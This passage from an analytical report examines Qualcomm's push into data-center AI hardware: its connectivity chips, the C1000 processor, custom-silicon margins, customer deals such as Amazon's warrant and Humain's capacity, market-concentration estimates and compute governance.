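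Independent evidence is more modest. In *Mojo* (2025), William Godoy and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory wrote four scientific programs in the Mojo language and compared them with versions written in Nvidia's and AMD's own tools, on an Nvidia H100 and an AMD MI300A. Mojo was competitive when memory bandwidth limited performance. It was slower on some arithmetic-heavy work and, on AMD's chip, on operations in which many threads update the same value. The memory result is encouraging for decode, but the researchers did not test language models or Qualcomm's chips.

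Amon wants Modular to stay open and work on every maker's hardware. This would help AMD as well as Qualcomm and make it easier for Qualcomm's own customers to leave, but Qualcomm has almost no share of the market, so it has more to gain than to lose. Keeping the software neutral may be harder, since Nvidia and AMD have less reason to share details of unreleased chips with a competitor's subsidiary.

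### Connectivity chips and the Alphawave purchase

Large models run on many accelerators at once, which must exchange data quickly. Qualcomm entered the business of connecting them in December 2025 by buying Alphawave, a London-listed chip designer whose founder and chief executive was Pialis. Alphawave specializes in SerDes, circuits that convert data into a fast stream of bits to send over a cable and convert it back at the other end.

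Qualcomm already makes chips for copper and optical links that carry 800 gigabits a second, including links of up to 20 kilometers between buildings. Its main competitors are Broadcom and Marvell, which have sold such chips to data centers for years. Pialis said in June that a leading hyperscaler had qualified the products, and in November Amon announced a deal with an unnamed hyperscaler for optical chips, Wheatley reported. These sales are good evidence that Qualcomm bought a useful business, though SemiAccurate thought the connectivity plans had "precious little Qualcomm input".

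Qualcomm also wants to connect the accelerators in a rack so that they work almost as one machine. Nvidia has sold such racks, with 72 GPUs each, since its Blackwell generation, using its own NVLink connections. Qualcomm's AI300 will use UALink and ESUN, two open standards that several companies support as alternatives to NVLink. Open standards should make it easier for customers to mix suppliers. But AI300 samples are due in 2028, which will put Qualcomm several years behind Nvidia.

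### The C1000 server processor

Agents also need ordinary processors (CPUs) to run code, search files and direct work to the accelerators. Pialis said in June that buyers could hardly find CPUs. Qualcomm's C1000, due in 2028, will have more than 250 cores running at over 5 gigahertz. The company plans separate versions for agents, general computing and controlling accelerators, and customers will be able to attach HBC to run AI models on the processor itself.

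Qualcomm's processor will not stand out for its core count. AMD announced a 256-core server processor, Venice, for 2026, with a successor planned for 2027, and Intel has one with 288 smaller cores. Speed could be an advantage, since Pialis said the cores would be more than 30% faster than any competitor's. Qualcomm also estimates more than twice the performance per watt, but again it compares a 2028 product with existing ones.

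The C1000 uses Arm's architecture, as the abandoned Centriq did. Software is a smaller obstacle than it was for Centriq because Amazon, Google and Microsoft now all run Arm-based processors of their own design. The C1000 will compete with those processors, Nvidia's Vera and a server chip that Arm announced in March 2026. Meta endorsed the C1000 by agreeing to use it, but had already signed up as the lead customer for Arm's chip. Amon acknowledged that the current shortage makes almost any server processor easy to sell, and that he expects "true competition" by the time Qualcomm's arrives.

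### Helping customers build competing chips

In custom silicon, the customer decides what the chip should do and often designs its main logic. A partner supplies ready-made parts, such as SerDes, prepares the design for the factory and manages production. Broadcom has done this for Google's TPUs and Marvell for Amazon's Trainium. Broadcom's revenue from AI chips was about $20 billion in fiscal 2025, four times the revenue Qualcomm hopes to get from its whole data-center business in fiscal 2027.

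This work makes Qualcomm a supplier to programs that compete with its own accelerators. If it helps a hyperscaler build a better inference chip, that customer has less reason to buy the AI250. Qualcomm can protect itself by putting HBC into custom designs and earning money from the technology either way, which Pialis is already offering to do. But hyperscalers have to show their partners product plans years in advance, so some may prefer Broadcom or Marvell, which don't sell competing accelerators.

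### How a lower gross margin can raise operating margin

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of making the chips. Operating margin also subtracts research, sales and administration. Palkhiwala said in June that custom silicon would have a gross margin "slightly below" Qualcomm's overall level but would raise operating margin. By July he called the gross margin "significantly lower" than the chip business's usual 48% to 50%, enough to reduce that business's average by 1.5 to 2 percentage points.

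If custom chips make up a tenth of the division's revenue, their gross margin must be 15 to 20 points below the rest of the division's, or roughly 29% to 34%. The figures below are illustrative, not Qualcomm's forecast.

| | Other chips | Custom chips | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $36.0 billion | $4.0 billion | $40.0 billion |
| Gross profit | $17.6 billion (49%) | $1.3 billion (32%) | $18.9 billion (47.3%) |
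| Operating expenses | $8.6 billion | $0.2 billion | $8.8 billion |
| Operating profit | $9.0 billion (25%) | $1.1 billion (27%) | $10.1 billion (25.2%) |

Custom chips can have low operating expenses because the customer often pays for much of the design and Qualcomm doesn't have to market the result. But in this example, the custom business would reduce operating margin if its expenses exceeded $280 million. At a gross margin of 45%, closer to what Palkhiwala described in June, the limit would be $800 million. His claim about operating margin could therefore still hold, but with much less room for error than when he made it.

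Qualcomm's long-term target for its chip division's operating margin, including data centers, is 30%. Custom chips with a 32% gross margin could reach that only if their operating expenses were no more than 2% of revenue. Qualcomm will probably need much higher margins on its accelerators and server processors, which it has to pay to develop before they bring in sales.

Those higher margins also make the chips harder to sell to hyperscalers. A chip with a 75% gross margin, about Nvidia's level, sells for four times its manufacturing cost. At 49% the price is about twice the manufacturing cost, and at 32% about one and a half times. An AI250 sold at Qualcomm's usual margin would therefore need to produce about a third more tokens per dollar of manufacturing cost than a hyperscaler's custom chip to offer the same value. The hyperscaler's design costs would narrow that gap, but by less the more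 chips it makes.

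## Who buys Qualcomm's chips, and what that means for the concentration of AI compute

Qualcomm's announced data-center customers include Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and the Saudi company Humain. Some of them have announced plans without giving quantities, and the largest figure, Amazon's $60 billion, is a maximum. Most of the machines will belong to companies that already own much of the world's AI computing power. Qualcomm can therefore take business from Nvidia without doing much to spread control of that computing power.

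### Humain's 200 megawatts

Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, was Qualcomm's first data-center customer, Amon told Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). In October 2025 the companies said Humain was aiming for 200 megawatts of AI200 and AI250 racks, starting in 2026. At 140 kilowatts per rack, 200 megawatts could power at most about 1,430 AI200 racks, or 80,000 cards. If cooling and other equipment used a quarter of the power, the rest could run about 60,000 cards.

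For a rough sense of scale, the research group Epoch AI estimates in *AI chip production* that Nvidia shipped about 890,000 B200 and B300 accelerators in the third quarter of 2025. At that rate, it shipped 80,000 in a little over eight days.

Neither Humain nor Qualcomm appears to have published how much of the 200 megawatts is running. The best public sign of use is Qualcomm's (2026) announcement in August that Adobe would be the first global software company to move AI work onto Humain's Qualcomm-accelerated platform. That suggests some hardware is in place, though possibly only a small amount.

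Humain is also buying from Qualcomm's competitors. It is adding 84 megawatts of Nvidia systems, including 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer, according to *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (The National, 2026). Combs (2026) reported a further expansion with AMD and Cisco (*Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco*).

### Meta and Microsoft

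Meta has agreed to take Qualcomm's C1000 server processors over several generations. Qualcomm (2026) describes the C1000 as "planned" for Meta's next servers, with production starting in the second half of 2028, and gives no quantity or value. The agreement is useful evidence that a demanding buyer likes the design, but weak evidence about revenue, since Meta has two years to change its plans and has also signed up for Arm's competing chip.

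The Microsoft agreement is vaguer. Qualcomm said at its June investor day that Microsoft would deploy HBC. But in a recorded message for the event, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, promised only that the two companies would build on the technology together. Microsoft might use HBC in a future version of its own Maia chip and never buy Qualcomm's cards in volume.

### What Amazon has agreed to

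On 8 September 2026 Qualcomm and Amazon announced that they would develop several generations of custom inference chips for AWS, Amazon's cloud business. They are also working on optical links that carry up to 1.6 terabits a second. As part of the deal, Qualcomm gave Amazon a warrant, the right to buy 25 million Qualcomm shares at a fixed price of $161.26 each, according to Futurum's *Qualcomm Lands $60 Billion Custom Silicon and 1.6T Optics Deal with AWS*, which cites Qualcomm's regulatory filing. Buying them all would cost Amazon about $4 billion and give it roughly 2.3% of the company.

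Amazon earns this right in stages, a process called vesting. The stages depend on commercial arrangements, purchase orders and actual purchases, according to Sidley (2026), Qualcomm's law firm. To earn the whole warrant, Amazon would have to buy $60 billion of chips and technology before the warrant expires on 3 September 2036.

The published terms reward Amazon for buying from Qualcomm but do not oblige it to. Reuters' *Qualcomm, Amazon to develop custom chips for AI data centers* (2026) suggests a firm order by describing the shares as "in exchange for $60 billion in business". If Amazon bought the full $60 billion at an even pace, Qualcomm would receive about $6 billion a year, more than its data-center target for all customers in fiscal 2027. If Amazon bought a tenth of the $60 billion, it would lose only the unvested part of the warrant.

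The warrant works like a discount that Qualcomm pays in shares. If Amazon buys the full $60 billion of products and Qualcomm's share price is $250 when Amazon uses the warrant, Amazon would gain $2.2 billion, or 3.7% of its spending. At a gross margin of 32%, Qualcomm would make $19.2 billion in gross profit on those sales, and the discount would equal about an eighth of that profit. AMD offered OpenAI a larger warrant, for up to 160 million shares, in October 2025. Deals like these show how much bargaining power the biggest buyers of AI chips have, even during a shortage.

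### Unnamed customers, China and smaller buyers

Qualcomm has not named the two hyperscalers whose purchase orders for custom chips Palkhiwala reported in July. Amazon may be one of them. The September announcement refers to an "expanded collaboration", which suggests the companies were already working together, but it doesn't mention the earlier orders. If Amazon is one of the two, adding its deal to those orders would count some of the same revenue twice.

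A "hyperscaler" could be a Chinese company such as ByteDance or Alibaba, but American export rules would limit what Qualcomm could sell it. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department agreed to consider sales to China case by case for chips below limits on both arithmetic performance and memory bandwidth, with the bandwidth limit set at 6.5 TB/s. An AI200 card is slightly above that, although the limit applies to each chip and a card can hold several. The AI250's target bandwidth is about 20 times the limit. If regulators count the bandwidth inside HBC, the feature Qualcomm promotes most would make its new accelerators harder to sell in China. A custom chip designed to stay under both limits could still qualify for case-by-case review.

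Smaller buyers are only beginning to try the hardware. On 17 November 2026, Cirrascale, a specialist cloud company, opened the AI200 to selected customers for evaluation, according to WebWire's *Qualcomm and Cirrascale Collaborate to Advance Next-Generation, Energy-Efficient AI Inference*. Qualcomm is also one of three chipmakers that have signed memoranda to supply the European Union's planned AI "gigafactories". The Next Web's *Qualcomm hands Amazon $4B of warrants to build custom silicon for AWS* (2026) reported that about €1 billion had been committed to that program, which the EU would have to divide among several sites and suppliers.

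### Where AI compute is concentrated

A different handful of companies dominates each stage of the supply chain. In chip design, Nvidia supplied about 66% of the AI compute shipped in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*. That share is based on H100-equivalents, which express each chip's peak arithmetic speed as a number of Nvidia H100s.

Manufacturing is far more concentrated. TSMC makes the AI processors of every designer in Voronoi's ranking except Huawei, so it made about 97% of the ranking's total compute. Qualcomm's entry brings TSMC more business and does little to diversify manufacturing.

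SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM. Counterpoint Research estimated that SK Hynix accounted for 62% of shipments in the second quarter of 2025, Micron for 21% and Samsung for 17%, though the split has probably changed since. Qualcomm avoids the HBM shortage by using LPDDR, but the same three companies lead the LPDDR market, so Qualcomm depends on much the same suppliers as Nvidia.

Epoch AI estimates in *Hyperscalers control most compute* that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about 25%, and Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). These estimates leave out chips smuggled into China and foreign data centers that Chinese companies rent.

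Owners of AI compute sometimes rent it to other companies. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs from cloud companies. Wallstreetcn's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司* reports that Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, expects the two companies to control most of the world's usable AI compute by 2028. His forecast depends on data centers that nobody has built yet, but it shows that ownership figures can leave out an important form of control.

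### How much a sixth chip designer would change

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of every company's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten equal companies score 1,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The table shows the index for chip design based on Voronoi's figures, and what it would be if Qualcomm had 5% and the other companies' shares shrank in proportion.

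| Designer | Share, late 2025 | Squared | Share with Qualcomm | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 65.6% | 4,298 | 62.3% | 3,879 |
| Google | 21.6% | 467 | 20.5% | 422 |
| AMD | 5.0% | 25 | 4.8% | 23 |
| Amazon | 4.9% | 24 | 4.7% | 22 |
| Huawei | 2.9% | 9 | 2.8% | 8 |
| Qualcomm | — | — | 5.0% | 25 |
| Index (rounded) | | 4,820 | | 4,380 |

The index falls by 9% but stays more than twice the threshold for a highly concentrated market. Nearly all of the fall comes from Nvidia's smaller share. If Qualcomm took its entire 5% share from Nvidia, the index would fall further, to about 4,220. If Qualcomm only replaced chips that Amazon already designs, the index would hardly change.

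These shares are uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had 61% and Amazon 10% in the third quarter of 2025, which gives an index of about 4,280, or 3,880 with Qualcomm included. Epoch AI says in *AI Chip Sales* that it is least confident about Amazon's chips.

The figures are also a year old. Epoch AI's Josh You estimated in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Google's shipments doubled from the previous quarter to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. But the whole market has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to his *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. At that rate, total shipments would have been about 9 million and Google's share 22%, almost the same as a year earlier.

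A 5% share is a high estimate for Qualcomm. *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that Nvidia's data-center revenue was $107.6 billion in its latest quarter, a rate of about $430 billion a year. Qualcomm's $15 billion target for fiscal 2029 is 3.5% of that, and it includes server processors and connectivity chips, which are not AI accelerators.

### Whose chip is an Amazon chip?

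Epoch AI counts TPUs as Google's chips, despite Broadcom's role in them. By the same method, a chip that Qualcomm builds for AWS would count as Amazon's, so Qualcomm's largest deal could add nothing to its measured share of chip design.

The index barely depends on this choice. If Qualcomm's custom chips for Amazon made up 5% of the market, the index would be about 4,380 with them under Qualcomm's name and 4,420 with them under Amazon's. But the choice affects how many suppliers other buyers appear to have. Amazon can decide who may use the chip, so a start-up can't buy one for its own data center and can only rent time on one if AWS offers it. A custom chip therefore makes Amazon less dependent on Nvidia but doesn't give the start-up another supplier.

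H100-equivalents may also understate Qualcomm's importance in inference, because they ignore memory bandwidth, the AI250's main strength. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI has created an Inference Performance Index to deal with this problem. Once Qualcomm's cards are on the market, its share of inference capacity would be a better test of its progress.

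### Does Qualcomm's entry spread control?

The case that Qualcomm's chips would make AI compute less concentrated is strongest for buyers who depend on Nvidia. Tunguz reported that hyperscalers spent $60.1 billion on Nvidia's data-center products in its latest quarter, and other customers spent $47.5 billion. Those other customers include smaller cloud companies and AI labs, which mostly don't design their own chips. An AI200 that anyone can buy, together with Modular's software, would give them another option and some bargaining power over price.

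Hyperscalers already have that bargaining power. Nvidia received 26.8 cents of every dollar that the five largest cloud operators spent on property and equipment in the June 2026 quarter, down from 33.2 cents three quarters earlier, according to *Hyperscale capex dollar is buying less Nvidia* (Chen, 2026). One likely reason is that the operators use their own chips. Higher spending on buildings, power and memory could also explain part of the fall, so Nvidia may not have lost that much of the chip market.

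More competition in chip design can increase concentration in the ownership of AI compute. Google owns more AI compute than any other company largely because it has its own chips, which make up almost 4 million of its roughly 5 million H100-equivalents. If Qualcomm helps Amazon build cheaper inference chips, Amazon can afford to own more of them.

The Gulf deals create a new owner of AI compute, but a small one. Patel forecasts that the world will add 30 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2026, and Humain's 200 megawatts with Qualcomm is 0.7% of that. Not all of Humain's compute will serve Saudi users, since 50 megawatts of Nvidia systems are for an American customer. Amazon is also opening its own cloud region in Saudi Arabia.

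Phones spread capacity much more widely. A billion phones that each read 80 gigabytes a second from memory would have as much total bandwidth as 3.6 million of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs. But nobody can combine them into one machine, and each can run only a model that fits in a few gigabytes of memory. Hybrid inference could therefore make people less dependent on the cloud for simple tasks while leaving the most capable models with the hyperscalers and their tenants.

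### What concentration means for regulation

Some researchers see an advantage in having few suppliers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to regulate than data or algorithms because large data centers are hard to hide, governments can deny chips to particular buyers, and officials can count the chips they allow. Regulation is easier still when a handful of companies control the supply. Governments could use their control over compute to see who is building powerful AI, direct compute toward uses they favor, or enforce rules. The paper also warns that badly designed controls could threaten privacy and concentrate power further.

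Qualcomm's entry would barely weaken this kind of regulation. The company is subject to American export law, and TSMC manufactures its advanced chips, as it does for its competitors. Officials would have one more designer to monitor, but a restriction on TSMC's output would still affect nearly everyone. They could keep that control over manufacturing even if many more companies owned data centers.

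The American government would have a say in how many chips Humain, a Saudi company, could buy and on what conditions, even though Humain would own the machines. The United States has required licences for exports of advanced AI chips to Saudi Arabia since 2023. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. At about 2 kilowatts each, including their share of the rack, those chips would draw roughly 70 megawatts. Humain has since announced more Nvidia capacity than that. An order of 80,000 AI200 cards would fit under the original limit only if each card counted as less than 44% of a GB300 and Humain bought nothing else. Unless Washington has raised the limit, Humain will need further approval for its full plan.

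In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, partly because better methods let smaller models do more. Her criticism applies mainly to rules that take effect when a model's training passes a fixed amount of compute. It applies less to export licences, which can restrict a buyer's total capacity regardless of how the buyer uses it.

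Toby Ord (2025) argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that if AI systems become more capable by doing more computation when they answer, a limit on training compute will miss much of what makes them powerful. Inference is also easier than training to divide among many sites, so regulators would have more places to watch. Inference chips like the AI250 could add to the difficulty, because a rule based on arithmetic speed would underrate them. The bandwidth limit in the January 2026 rules for China is one way to address this, but regulators would have to decide whether data that never leave an HBC stack count toward it.
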